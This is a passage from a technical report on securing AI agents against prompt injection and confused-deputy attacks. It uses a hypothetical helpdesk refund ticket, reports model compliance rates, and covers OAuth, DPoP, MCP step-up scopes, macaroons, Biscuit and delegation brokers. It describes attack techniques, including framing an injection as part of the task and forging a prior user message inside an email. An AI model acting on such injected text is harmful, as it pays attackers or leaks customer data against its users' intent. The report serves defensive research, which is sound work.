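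There is some evidence that a sixth case involved a real attacker. A personal blog, astral100, reports that on 28 January 2026 an attacker opened an issue on the public repository of Cline, an AI coding assistant, and that this began an incident in which one bot installed another. The blog describes it as a confused deputy attack. A single blog is weak evidence, but the method needs only a free GitHub account, so there is no reason to think that only researchers would try it.

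### How often models comply

Each demonstration depended on the model following the attacker's text at least once. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports how often 27 models did so in a controlled test from June 2026. Each trial gave a model a task, content containing an injection, and tools that could do real harm outside a sandbox. The attack counted as successful if the model issued the unauthorised call or produced a planted secret.

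The 15 flagship models attempted the unauthorised action in 18.9% of trials on average, compared with 60.3% for 12 cheaper models. Two of the cheaper models, gpt-4o-mini and glm-4.5-air, attempted it in every trial, while Google's gemini-3.1-pro-preview, a flagship, never did. The difference matters for the helpdesk agent because a company might choose a cheaper model for high-volume, routine work such as answering tickets.

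These figures are rates of attempted actions, and the sandbox blocked any real harm. A deployed agent could have other safeguards that would stop some attempts. Mellafe Zuvic gives no confidence intervals for the two averages, and each group contains models far above the group's average. He inferred from price which models companies use for routine work, without data on actual deployments. Developers have released newer models since June.

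The wording of the injection made a large difference. In a separate set of runs, Mellafe Zuvic compared a crude demand with a version that presented the same action as a necessary step in the user's task.

| Model | Attempts after a crude demand | Attempts when presented as part of the task | Paired trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| glm-4.7 | 28.3% | 100% | 46 |
| gemma-3-12b-it | 0% | 57.1% | 70 |
| mistral-large | 2.7% | 45.9% | 74 |

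A developer who had tested gemma-3-12b-it only with crude demands would have concluded that it was safe. But more careful wording doesn't always help the attacker. With Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, it raised the attack success rate in English from 32% to 52% but lowered it in Spanish from 24% to 4%. Mellafe Zuvic cautions that the model's trouble with the test's format may explain the drop. All the runs used scenarios by a single author, each with one exchange and one way of delivering the injection.

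Developers' own tests of new models give lower attack success rates, but even Claude Opus 5's score of zero successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios leaves some uncertainty. If the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks a browser agent will meet, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. Real attackers, however, look for wording that works rather than choosing attacks at random.

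### Whether training can solve the problem

Prompt injection could become rare even if it can't be eliminated. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes it as a structural feature of language models, "not a fixable bug". But if developers keep training models on attacks, the success rate might fall so low that deployers could treat it like any other small operational risk. The success rate in Gray Swan's test fell by more than half between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, which gives this view some support.

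Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that developers are training models to spot the wrong thing, namely instructions hidden in data. Suppose someone emails an agent to request a travel refund and writes that the head of department has approved it. Nothing in the email looks like an attack, but the agent should pay only if the approval is real. An agent that ignores all such statements will also ignore genuine approvals.

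Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's alternative starts from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. On this theory, whether passing on information is appropriate depends on five things: who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and on what authority it moves. They ask the same five questions about an agent's actions. The questions are useful in attack D on the refund ticket, where sending the customer his own address would be fine but sending him another customer's address is a breach, even though the tool, the recipient and the kind of information are the same. They argue that many attacks work by giving the agent a false answer to one of the questions, for example by making a stranger's request look like the user's.

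They then make an informal impossibility argument, with a proof of its central step. Imagine two situations that look identical to the agent when it has to decide. In one, the head of department has approved the refund. In the other, an attacker has invented the approval. Since the agent has the same information in both, it must pay with the same probability p in both. Then:

chance of paying the attacker + chance of refusing the genuine claim = p + (1 − p) = 1

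Training can change p, but lowering one risk raises the other by the same amount. The agent can avoid this trade-off only by getting more evidence, for instance by checking a cryptographic signature, looking up a record or asking the user.

This differs from the theorem by Pant and colleagues, which concerns how a language model represents text internally. The trade-off here would apply equally to a human clerk with the same email and no telephone. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also acknowledge that their proof doesn't show such indistinguishable pairs always exist. That depends on what the agent can verify. In attack C, where the customer falsely says his parcel was late, the agent has a tool for looking up delivery records. If those records are reliable, a well-trained agent that consults them can tell the honest ticket from the dishonest one and handle both correctly.

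Their experiments give more direct evidence about current models. They set up an email assistant based on Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-6 and told it, in effect, to read and summarise emails but not to send anything on the user's behalf. Ordinary emails that falsely claimed that the assistant was allowed to reply succeeded in 0.67% of cases. Then they had a second copy of the same model write the emails. This attacker had the assistant's standing instructions and received feedback after each failure, with up to 15 rounds in each of three separate runs. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, and its first email was enough in 61.4%.

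The most common successful trick was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it in the email. The assistant had flagged one such email as a prompt injection when it lacked the forged message, but it accepted the version with the forgery as the user's own instruction. The best emails worked unchanged on other companies' models, in 63.3% of cases on gpt-5.4 and 92.6% on gemini-3-pro. An attacker could therefore develop an email on a model he rents and use it on an agent he has never tested.

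The result shows that a low attack success rate on fixed tests is little assurance against a determined attacker. It is less convincing as evidence that training must fail, because the forged message can be checked against the runtime's record of what the user typed, which does not include quotations in a stranger's email. Developers could train models to disregard such quotations, or check them with ordinary code, and lose few legitimate actions. The impossibility argument applies more strongly to facts that only outsiders know.

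Training that improves a model's resistance to familiar attacks can also make it worse at judging what its user has permitted. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested SecAlign, a version of Meta's LLaMA-3.3-70B trained to resist prompt injection. When the user had asked only for a summary, the original model replied to 54.0% of emails that claimed prior authorisation, while SecAlign replied to 88.2%. Both models resisted all 4,300 attacks in a set of older, more obvious injections, but SecAlign reported only 54.6% of them to the user, compared with 89.8% for the original. These results cover one training method on one fairly old model, so they don't show that training in general has this effect.

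Software that screens incoming text for injections did no better on these emails. The researchers wrote 4,200 pairs of emails that were identical except that one claimed authority where the other had a neutral clause. Two of Meta's detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling them apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector given only the email cannot check what the user authorised.

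Other results in the same study support the optimists. In 100 scenarios, a colleague's email combined a request the agent was allowed to carry out with one it wasn't. OpenAI's gpt-5.2 carried out the forbidden request in 65% of them, the newer gpt-5.4 in 34% and claude-sonnet-4-6 in 6%. When the user stated explicitly that messages to outsiders needed her approval, gpt-5.4 and claude-sonnet-4-6 never carried out the forbidden request, and gpt-5.2 did so in 12% of scenarios. Newer models did better, and clear instructions helped all three. But users often give vague instructions, and no one in this test was trying to deceive the agent.

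Training a model to resist false data is harder than training it to resist hidden instructions, because a model that refuses every instruction in a ticket must still decide which of the ticket's factual claims to rely on. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) misled agents with false data rather than instructions. They got browser agents, including Claude in Chrome, to click where the attacker wanted, and coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to run the attacker's code. They attribute this to agents' failure to keep trusted data separate from untrusted data.

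Training will probably keep reducing the success rate of attacks, especially those developers have already seen. The argument that agents will always be vulnerable holds only where an agent must act on claims it cannot check, and deployers can make those situations rarer. It is still unclear how often attackers who adapt will succeed, since their measured success rates range from a few per cent to nearly 100 per cent.

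### A small rate and many tickets

Suppose training reduces the success rate to 0.1% per hostile ticket. This is close to what Opus 5's result in Gray Swan's test implies. If every attempt had the same independent chance, 2.0% within 15 attempts would mean about 0.13% for each one. Now suppose attackers send the helpdesk 10,000 hostile tickets:

expected successes = 0.001 × 10,000 = 10

If each of 10,000 tickets independently has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99%. An attacker would need about 693 tickets for an even chance of at least one success.

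Real tickets would not be independent. An attacker whose ticket works can send it again, which would raise the total. However, a deployer might notice thousands of strange tickets and block their senders, though an attacker who needs only one success can spread the attempts over months and many accounts.

The cost of those ten successful attacks depends on the agent's permissions. They cost the company $9,000 if the agent can refund $900 to any card, but $120 if it can refund only a $12 delivery charge to the card that paid for the order. In the second case, the money goes to customers who placed real orders.

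## Tokens that are harder to steal and narrower in reach

Since 2020, the IETF has developed several extensions to OAuth that make a stolen token less useful. Some tie a token to a private key. Others limit which servers accept it, which transactions it authorises or how long it lasts. Current proposals for securing agents build on these extensions, each of which stops a real kind of attacker. But none of them stops attack B, in which the customer who wrote ticket 4711 asks for a $900 refund and never steals a token.

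### Tokens tied to a private key

A sender-constrained token works only together with a private key that its rightful holder keeps. OAuth has two standard ways to make one.

The older method uses the encrypted connection itself. In ordinary TLS, the protocol behind secure web addresses, only the server proves its identity with a certificate. In mutual TLS, the client also presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (Campbell, Bradley and colleagues) describes how an authorisation server can bind a token to the client's certificate. The authorisation server stores a hash of the certificate with the token. The resource server then hashes the certificate the client used for the connection and refuses the token if the two hashes differ. A thief who copies the token from a log cannot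 use it, because they lack the private key needed to open a connection with that certificate.

Mutual TLS works poorly when a proxy or load balancer sits between the agent and the resource server. Kasselman and colleagues note that these intermediaries often end one TLS connection and start another, so the server receives the intermediary's certificate instead of the agent's.

Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, move the proof from the connection into the request. The runtime generates a pair of keys, and the authorisation server ties the token to the public one. With each request the runtime then sends a short document, the DPoP proof, which it signs with the private key. Besides a type label and the name of the signature algorithm, the proof has these fields:

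| Field | Content | What the resource server checks |
|---|---|---|
| jwk | The runtime's public key | The token is tied to this key |
| jti | A unique identifier for this proof | It has not seen the identifier before, if it keeps track |
| htm | The HTTP method, such as POST | The request uses this method |
| htu | The address of the request, without any query | The request went to this address |
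| iat | The time of signing | The proof is recent |
| ath | A hash of the access token | The hash matches the token in the request |
| nonce | A value from the server, if it demands one | The value is one it recently issued |

Someone who steals only the token cannot produce a proof. If they also capture an old proof, they can reuse it only for a short time, at the same address and with the same method. They cannot reuse it at all if the server records the identifiers of used proofs.

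The table does not include the request body. Suppose the helpdesk accepts refunds as POST requests to a single address, with the order, amount and card in the body. The worker's $12 refund and the ticket's $900 refund then need proofs with the same method and address. An attacker who controls a proxy that decrypts traffic could intercept the $12 request, change the amount and forward it with a proof that is still valid. DPoP's designers deliberately left the body out to keep the mechanism simple, and TLS protects the body in most setups.

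Other mechanisms do cover the body. Kasselman and colleagues describe one built on HTTP Message Signatures, in which the client signs the method, the target and a digest (a hash) of the content. If the proxy changed the amount, the digest would no longer match. But this doesn't stop attack B, because of the order in which things happen:

1. The model reads the ticket and proposes a refund of $900 to the card it names.
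2. The runtime writes those values into the body of a request.
3. The runtime computes the digest of that body and signs it with its own private key.
4. The helpdesk verifies the signature and confirms that the real runtime sent exactly this request.

The attacker doesn't need the key, because the runtime signs the request for him. Keeping the key in tamper-proof hardware would make it harder to steal but would not change any of the four steps.

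### Tokens for one server

An agent may connect to dozens of tool servers, some of them written by strangers. If one server could take the token it receives and use it at another, the least trustworthy server would put all the rest at risk. Audience restriction prevents this. Under RFC 8707, when the client requests a token, it includes a "resource" parameter with the address of the server where it intends to use the token. The authorisation server can then issue a token for that server alone, and any other server should reject it.

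The Model Context Protocol (MCP)'s *Authorization*, in its release of 28 July 2026, requires a client to send the parameter both when it asks for the user's approval and when it collects the token, whether or not the authorisation server supports it. An MCP server must check that each token was meant for it, and must not pass a token that was not meant for it on to another service. The same release requires a client to store the credentials it uses to identify itself under the name of the authorisation server that issued them. The client must never use them with another authorisation server, so a malicious one cannot collect them (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

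Authorisation is optional in MCP, so these rules apply only where a developer chooses to use them. They cover servers that an agent reaches over HTTP. A server that runs as a program on the user's machine should take its credentials from its environment instead. The core rules have clients send ordinary bearer tokens, so a thief can still use a stolen token at the server it was meant for.

Audience restriction stops a dishonest server from reusing a token at another server, but it doesn't stop the agent from carrying data between services. Suppose an agent has one token for email and another for a public forum. A comment on the forum could lead the model to read an email and post its contents, as happened with Comet. The runtime would use the correct token for each call, so the audience checks on both servers would pass.

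### Consent reused at a shared gateway

MCP's mandatory security requirements also cover "confused deputy" attacks. In OAuth discussions of MCP, the term often refers to a flaw in shared gateways unrelated to language models.

Imagine a gateway that connects many different clients to a calendar service. The gateway has registered with the calendar's authorisation server once, so it uses a single client identifier for everybody. The attack goes like this:

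1. A user connects an honest client through the gateway and approves access to her calendar. The calendar's authorisation server leaves a cookie in her browser to remember that she approved the gateway.
2. An attacker registers his own client with the gateway and gives a return address that he controls. He sends the user a link that starts the authorisation process for his client.
3. She follows the link. The calendar's authorisation server recognises the gateway's identifier and the cookie, skips the consent screen and sends the gateway an authorisation code.
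4. The gateway completes the process and sends a code of its own to the attacker's return address.
5. The attacker exchanges this code for a token and can now reach her calendar through the gateway.

The gateway applied the user's consent for one client to a different client. It can prevent this by showing its own consent screen for each new client before it contacts the calendar service. It should also send authorisation codes only to the exact return address that the approved client registered.

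This matches Hossen's account of the confused deputy, since the authority comes from the user and the return address comes from the attacker. But here the attacker gets his own token, and ordinary code can prevent the attack by recording which clients each user has approved. That check would not help in ticket 4711, where the only client is one the worker really did approve. A vendor that says its MCP server prevents confused deputy attacks may have fixed the gateway flaw and done nothing about injection.

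### Passing access down a chain

A tool often has to call other services to do its job. The helpdesk's refund tool, for example, may call a payment service. Forwarding the agent's token to these services is the simplest approach, but Kasselman and colleagues call this an anti-pattern because it spreads a powerful token across more systems, any of which might leak it.

With token exchange, which the IETF standardised in 2020 as RFC 8693, the tool sends the token it received to an authorisation server and gets back a new one for the payment service. The new token can have a different audience and fewer scopes. The tool can also send a second token to identify itself, and the server may then issue a token that names the worker as the user and the refund tool as the "actor" working on her behalf. If the agent called the tool, the token can list the agent as an earlier actor.

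The payment service checks the new token's signature, audience and scopes, and can base its decision on both the user and the current actor. Under the standard, earlier actors are listed only for information and must not affect the decision. *Least-Privilege MCP Tool Calls* describes how this approach complements sender-constrained tokens, which identify the client, by preserving the chain of programs that acted for the user. The helpdesk would reject a token stolen from the payment service, and an investigator can see which program did what.

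The record's usefulness depends on the identities in it. Minutes of a July 2026 IETF meeting summarise a talk by Karthik Rampalli about agents that start other agents. The new agents use the first agent's credentials, so every request appears to come from the first agent. Even with separate identities, the record for attack B would accurately show only that the refund tool acted for the agent and the agent acted for the worker. The customer who wrote the ticket would not appear, because he never authenticated to anything in the chain.

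Each exchange also requires a call to an authorisation server, unlike macaroons, a kind of token that any holder can narrow without asking anyone.

Kasselman and colleagues recommend a more specific token, the transaction token, for services made up of many small internal programs. When a request arrives, the service exchanges the access token for a short-lived transaction token. The issuer can add the caller's network address, details such as the amount, and a unique identifier for the transaction. The internal programs pass this token along instead of the access token and can check each request against it. An attacker who finds it in a log or a crash dump cannot use it to start a new transaction or increase the amount. For now, transaction tokens mostly work within one organisation's systems, although some participants at the July meeting mentioned proposals to extend them.

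A transaction token can contain the amount that attack B changes, but it is issued too late to prevent the change. The helpdesk asks for the token after the agent's request has arrived. If the request is for $900, the token records $900 and then protects that amount from being changed to $9,000 or back to $12. OAuth's Rich Authorization Requests format could carry a limit set in advance, but someone still has to work out what the limit should be.

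### Agents as workloads

Kasselman and colleagues combine most of these mechanisms in their draft on agents, which treats an agent as a workload, meaning a running piece of software that needs its own identity. In the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), the minutes of a June meeting of the working group on workload identity (WIMSE), Pieter Kasselman says he wrote the draft because people tended to invent new protocols for AI, although AI is software and nobody has to start from scratch. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account of the draft's origins, calls the problem an "assembly gap" rather than a gap in the standards.

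The draft gives every agent exactly one identifier, a web-style address, and a credential that ties the identifier to a cryptographic key. Credentials must have an expiry time and should be short-lived, so that a stolen one soon stops working even if nobody notices the theft. The system renews them automatically. Kasselman and colleagues advise against fixed API keys, which typically last a long time and work for anyone who has them.

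Before issuing or renewing a credential, the system can also check the integrity of the agent's software, where the agent is running and how it is configured. This could catch an attacker who has replaced part of the agent's code. It might also have caught the attack on Kiro, which rewrote a settings file, if the check had covered that file. But Ticket 4711 changes neither code nor settings, so an agent that reads it would pass the check and receive a fresh credential.

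Keeping credentials away from the model, as the draft requires, doesn't help against this ticket either. The runtime can prove its identity, but that doesn't make the model's proposals trustworthy.

Kasselman and colleagues call the agent's task its "mission". They expect a planning step to translate the mission, usually a few sentences of ordinary language, into the resources and permissions the agent needs before it asks for access. Their July 2026 text leaves this translation out of scope. For the helpdesk, this step would turn "refund the $12 delivery charge if the parcel was late" into permission for one refund of at most $12 on order 88. If the planner has to read the ticket to find out which order it concerns, the customer could influence the permissions as well as the agent's calls.

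Karl McGuinness, whose writing on missions the draft acknowledges, sees the same omission in the tools for authorising single calls. In *Least-Privilege MCP Tool Calls Need a Mission*, he compares having the client present a token narrowed to one action with having the server ask a separate service whether to allow the exact call. Both approaches can authorise a call well, but neither includes a description of the user's task.

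Responses to the draft have been mixed but mostly friendly. At the June meeting, Yaron Sheffer supported the work but said it felt like a "shopping list of standards", and he wanted it to explain how WIMSE's standards and OAuth fit together. Paul Carleton, speaking from the MCP side, said that businesses ask in every conversation how to authenticate agents. In July, one participant objected that the draft conflated definitions, and another doubted that all agents are workloads. The group still adopted the draft, and by 9 September a working-group draft, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, had replaced it.

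Others at the IETF want to address the model's choice of call more directly. Sangam Das (2026) points out in *tool_use Is Not invoke()* that the runtime carries out whatever tool name and arguments the model printed, while OAuth's checks happen around that moment, not at it. The paper is an individual proposal with no official standing. In early September he also started a discussion on an IETF mailing list about binding OAuth-authorised calls to specific arguments (IETF, 2026). Whether this would help depends on where the arguments come from. If the runtime binds a token to the model's proposal after the model has read the ticket, the binding protects the $900 in that proposal, just as a signature does.

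### How scopes accumulate

OAuth's scopes work best when a client has few of them. MCP's rules encourage clients to start with few scopes and request more as needed, a process called step-up authorisation. WunderGraph's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* gives an example from the company's own software, in which an agent first gets a scope to connect, then one to list the available tools, then one to call tools, plus any scope the specific tool requires. Reading employee records and changing them require different scopes.

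When a call needs a scope that the token lacks, the MCP server should refuse it with status 403 and name the missing scope. A client that acts for a user should then go back to the authorisation server and ask for a new token, with

scopes to request = scopes requested before ∪ scopes named in the refusal

where ∪ means that the client combines the two lists. It does so because the server has to name only the scopes for the current call. If the client asked for those alone, its new token would lack the scopes it was using a minute earlier. The Agentic AI Foundation connects the rule to long-running tasks, which may span several systems and need further privileges as new information comes in.

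Suppose the helpdesk offers its tools through an MCP server, and the agent starts without any scopes. Ticket 4711 contains a request for the customer list, as in attack A.

| What the agent tries to do | Scope the server requires | Scopes the client asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Read ticket 4711 | tickets:read | tickets:read |
| Look up order 88 | orders:read | tickets:read, orders:read |
| Refund $12 | refunds:write | tickets:read, orders:read, refunds:write |
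| Export the customer list | customers:export | tickets:read, orders:read, refunds:write, customers:export |

The worker's task requires the first three calls, and the ticket causes the fourth. The server correctly refuses the fourth. The runtime then follows MCP's recommendation and asks for a token that would allow the export, so the customer has used an injected call to request a permission the agent didn't have. If this requires the worker's approval, she sees a genuine request from her own agent on the real authorisation server's page, shortly after approving three others. If she approves it too, the runtime retries the call and the export succeeds.

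An agent that acts on its own behalf has no user to ask. MCP allows it either to request the extra scope or to give up. If it requests the scope, the authorisation server grants or refuses it according to its policy. MCP also tells clients to limit retries and advises them to track repeated attempts. These measures prevent one ticket from producing endless requests, but an attacker needs only one request to be approved.

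Legitimate approvals also create risks. Suppose the worker needs the customer list on Monday and approves the export. The scope stays in the token, and a client with a refresh token can stay connected for weeks, so a ticket that arrives on Thursday can cause an export without any new request. MCP's formula also refers to scopes the client *requested*, though its stated purpose is to preserve those the user *granted*. A client that follows the formula literally may ask again for a scope the worker has already refused, in the same request as others she wants to keep.

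Even so, step-up authorisation is safer than granting everything at the start. In the original version of the refund ticket, the agent already had the export scope, so attack A needed no approval. With step-up authorisation, the attack fails if the worker refuses or the runtime doesn't prompt for approval. An MCP server may also choose the required scope based on a call's arguments. The helpdesk could require a separate scope for refunds above $50, and attack B would then trigger a refusal too. But once the worker had approved one large refund, the client would keep that scope along with the others.

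Per-call checks could avoid some of this. A draft MCP profile from OpenID (2026) lists what these checks need beyond OAuth, including the identities of the agent and the user and the specific resources each call affects. A runtime could also discard its token after every ticket and start again with the smallest set of scopes, but it would then have to ask the worker more often. MCP's step-up procedure includes steps for adding scopes but none for giving them up when a task ends.

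## Permissions that can only shrink when passed on

MCP's step-up procedure lets an agent's permissions grow during a task. In a capability system, by contrast, each holder of a permission can narrow it before passing it on, but later holders cannot widen it again. Hardy's experience with the Tymshare compiler convinced him that capability systems were necessary, and in 2026 several research groups proposed versions of them for agents.

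### Naming a resource and holding the right to it

Most operating systems separate a file's name from the right to open it. A program asks for the file by name, and the system checks whether that program may open it. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) call this kind of authority "ambient" because a program uses it without selecting it. They compare it to a door without a lock that opens automatically when a permitted person walks up.

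In a capability system, a program can refer to a resource only by presenting a capability, which both identifies the resource and shows the right to use it. A caller who lacks that right therefore cannot name the resource in a request, and so cannot get a deputy to use the deputy's own right instead.

If Tymshare had used capabilities, it would have given the compiler a capability for (SYSX)STAT, and each user would have supplied one for her debugging file instead of typing its name. A user without a capability for (SYSX)BILL could not have supplied one, so the compiler could not have overwritten the billing records on her behalf.

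Hardy later worked on KeyKOS, an operating system that does everything through capabilities. He had feared that capabilities would fill most of the storage, but the systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones with access lists, because capabilities replaced so many other mechanisms. He was less impressed by systems that added capabilities to traditional permissions. In some of them, the combined disadvantages outweighed the gains. The same could happen with agents if, for example, a runtime holds a narrow capability for one refund and also a broad OAuth token for the whole helpdesk. The narrow capability then adds no protection.

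Miller and colleagues also distinguish capabilities from keys. In what they regard as true capability systems, the operating system keeps track of each capability, and a program can pass one only to a program it can already reach. The holder of a key can copy it for anyone, and people can name a door without having its key. Tokens sent over the web behave like keys. A refund request identifies order 88 in its body and carries the token separately, so the deputy still has to match the right token to the right request.

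### How macaroons work

Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, describe a token for web services that any holder can narrow without contacting the issuer. A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of conditions called caveats, and one signature. The signature comes from HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short code. Anyone with the key can compute the code, but nobody can work back from the code to the key. Each code serves as the key for the next one:

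sig₀ = HMAC(root key, identifier)

sigᵢ = HMAC(sigᵢ₋₁, caveatᵢ)

Suppose the helpdesk's refund service uses macaroons, and the worker's own software narrows one for ticket 4711 before the agent reads the ticket.

1. The refund service issues a macaroon with the identifier "permit-305". It computes sig₀ = HMAC(root key, "permit-305") and never reveals the root key.
2. The worker's software adds the caveat "order = 88", computes sig₁ = HMAC(sig₀, "order = 88") and removes sig₀ from the new macaroon.
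3. It adds "amount ≤ $12", computes sig₂ = HMAC(sig₁, "amount ≤ $12") and removes sig₁.
4. The agent's runtime receives the identifier, the two caveats and sig₂.

When the runtime requests a refund, the service recomputes the whole chain from its root key and compares the result with sig₂. It then checks the request against every caveat. A $12 refund on order 88 passes, and the $900 refund in attack B fails.

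An attacker who controls the agent completely still can't remove the $12 limit. He would need sig₁, because a macaroon with only the first caveat must end in that signature. The runtime never received sig₁, and he can't compute it from sig₂. Changing the second caveat to "amount ≤ $900" also requires sig₁. He can use sig₂ to append "amount ≤ $900" as a third caveat, but the $12 limit would still apply.

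This protection fails if the agent can obtain an earlier version of the macaroon. *Macaroons Escalated Quickly*, a post from the hosting company Fly.io, points out that a macaroon without caveats restricts nothing, and advises services to reject one. If a runtime stores the original "permit-305" to derive a new macaroon for each ticket, it must keep the original where the agent's tools can't read it.

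The two caveats also permit more than the worker intended. Neither specifies a card, so without a third caveat the agent could still send $12 to a stranger's card. Repetition is harder to prevent, because the service checks each request separately and would approve the same $12 refund a hundred times. To enforce a total, the service has to keep a count outside the token. Surapani and colleagues describe limiting the combined effect of permitted actions as one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorisation.

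Birgisson and colleagues consider their main innovation to be the third-party caveat, which requires proof from another service, such as confirmation that a user has logged in there. Such a caveat could stop attack C, the false claim that a parcel was late, if the worker's software added one requiring the delivery company to confirm the delay. The caveat contains a new key, encrypted once for the delivery company and once for the refund service. If the delivery company's records show a late delivery, the company uses the key to sign a second macaroon, which the runtime sends along with the first. Neither service needs to read the ticket. This works only if the delivery company is willing to run such a service and somebody other than the customer has recorded the relevant facts.

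A macaroon is still a bearer token, so anyone who steals it can use it within the limits of its caveats. A caveat can reduce this risk by tying the macaroon to a network address or a private key. Birgisson and colleagues propose structuring OAuth tokens as macaroons, which would let a service keep its existing login and consent procedures. The overhead was small in their Python prototype, where adding a caveat took about 55 microseconds and verifying a macaroon took about 96.

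### Biscuit

Only the service that issued a macaroon can verify it, because verification requires the root key and anyone with that key could also rewrite the caveats. This is inconvenient when an agent's permission has to work at several services run by different organisations.

Biscuit is a token format that uses public-key signatures. The issuer signs the first block of data with a private key, and any service with the matching public key can verify it. Each block's signature also covers a public key for the next block. To narrow the token's permissions, its holder appends a block and signs it with the corresponding private key. According to Biscuit's documentation, changing or removing a block makes the signature check fail.

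Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) gives a second reason for the design. A macaroon's caveat is only a string of bytes, and every developer has to invent a way to write and test conditions. Biscuit supplies a logic language for this, a variant of Datalog. The limits on the refund would look something like this:

`check if operation("refund"), order(88), amount($a), $a <= 12`

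The first block of a Biscuit token contains the basic rights, and the language prevents later blocks from adding to them. In the documentation's example, a token with four rights to files takes up 249 bytes, and 385 after its holder restricts it to reading one file. A token can carry an expiry date, but to cancel one early, the service must keep a separate record of cancelled tokens. Biscuit has been an Eclipse Foundation project since 2025.

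### Handing permissions from agent to agent

Narrowing permissions matters more when one agent hands part of its work to another. The helpdesk agent might pass the refund to a payments agent, which could call an agent that converts currencies. If they all share the first agent's token, an attacker whose ticket misleads any one of them can use every permission the token grants.

AgentCap, which Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, developed at Virginia Tech, sets exact conditions for a handover. If a parent agent's permission has an action, a resource, a number of remaining calls, an expiry time and a number of further handovers, the child's permission must satisfy:

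action′ = action and resource′ = resource

calls′ ≤ calls and expiry′ ≤ expiry

handovers′ < handovers

Because the last number always falls, every chain of agents ends. AgentCap also ties each permission to one session and one line of parents and children. An agent outside that line can exchange messages with the others but cannot use their permissions. Other designs, such as AIP, build on Biscuit. *InterSAGE* (2026) describes AIP as combining an agent's identity, its narrowed permissions and a record of their origin in one append-only chain that works with MCP.

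Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, assume that an attacker may control everything a model outputs. Even then, they argue, the agent should be unable to exceed the authority that someone explicitly delegated to it. They derive eight requirements:

| Requirement | What it demands |
|---|---|
| R1: Traceable delegation | Cryptographic evidence links every permission to a grant by a human |
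| R2: Narrowing | A handover can reduce a permission but never widen it |
| R3: Sender-constrained credentials | A stolen token does not work for another program |
| R4: Short lifetimes | Tokens expire soon after issue |
| R5: Rotation | The system replaces keys and secrets automatically |
| R6: Revocation | A cancellation promptly reaches every enforcement point, the code outside the model that allows or refuses each call |
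| R7: Audit | A tamper-evident log links every privileged action to a chain of delegation |
| R8: Independence from the model | Infrastructure decides whether to allow a call, and the model never does |

They consider R8 the most important, because if a model decides who gets access, anyone who controls the model can get access. Existing standards cover most of the others separately, but none covers all eight.

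Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and tools. At each handover, the agent delegating a subtask gives the broker its token. The broker issues a new token that covers only that subtask, works only for the receiving agent and soon expires. Because the broker takes part in every handover, this is more like OAuth's token exchange than like macaroons, which can be narrowed offline. The broker also checks every tool call against the token's caveats.

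A test of the broker used 2,000 random delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible combinations of tool and resource. A compromised sub-agent could reach an average of 1.5 combinations, compared with all 8,100 when the agents shared a bearer token. The broker rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens and also resisted 11 deliberate attacks on its design. A decision took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to produce a call.

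These figures show that the broker works as designed with almost no loss of speed, but not how much it would protect a real company. The environment was synthetic, and the researchers wrote the comparison system themselves, giving it a token that permitted everything. A typical OAuth token has scopes, so its holder would reach fewer than 8,100 actions. The 1.5 is the average size of the subtasks. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that the ratio depends on these choices, and emphasise more that a sub-agent's reach stays the same however large the environment grows. They ran no live model. They also work for VotalAI, which sells a product built on the same principles, and have not released the broker's code.

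The broker's protection against confused deputies has a more basic gap, because it refuses only calls that exceed the token's caveats. It stops attack B if the caveats limit the refund to $12, but not if they allow refunds of any amount on order 88.

### An agent that holds several capabilities

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) makes a bolder claim, that limiting an agent to the permissions shared by everyone in the chain of delegation rules out the confused deputy altogether:

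effective authority = user's authority ∩ agent's authority ∩ sub-agent's authority

where ∩ means that only permissions on every list count. This would have saved Tymshare's billing file, because the person who typed its name had also started the compiler and so belonged to the chain. The customer who wrote ticket 4711 isn't in the chain, so his lack of authority never enters the calculation. Nor would it help to include him. He has no right to issue refunds, so the agent would lose the right too, and could not pay even the $12 he may be owed.

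Surapani and colleagues avoid this mistake by using two separate graphs. The first records who passed authority to whom, and in a well-designed system authority can only shrink each time it is passed on. The second records where content came from and where it can go. They argue that a decision about a tool call must use both graphs, and capabilities supply only the first.

The underlying problem is that a ticket contains words, not capabilities. In Hardy's model, anyone who wants a deputy to act on a resource must give the deputy the right to it. A language model instead reads a name or description in the ticket and chooses which of the agent's own capabilities to use. Someone with no right to a resource can therefore name it in a ticket, and the agent may act on it, which capabilities were supposed to prevent.

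Miller and colleagues foresaw a version of this problem. They write that removing ambient authority makes it possible to build a deputy that nobody can confuse, but doesn't guarantee it. A person who tries every key on the ring until one opens the door is still at risk, and so is a runtime that attaches whichever stored token fits the model's proposal. Their remedy is to label each key with its purpose on receipt. An ordinary program follows such labels because its programmer wrote code to do so, but a model processes them as more text in the same context as the ticket.

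Suppose the worker asks her agent to answer ticket 4711 and to email the customer list to the company's accountant. The agent receives four capabilities: read this ticket, reply to it, read the customer list and write to the accountant. Each is narrow and necessary for the work. The ticket contains an instruction to paste the customer list into the reply. If the model follows it, the agent reads the list with one capability and sends it to the customer with another, and neither call exceeds its capability.

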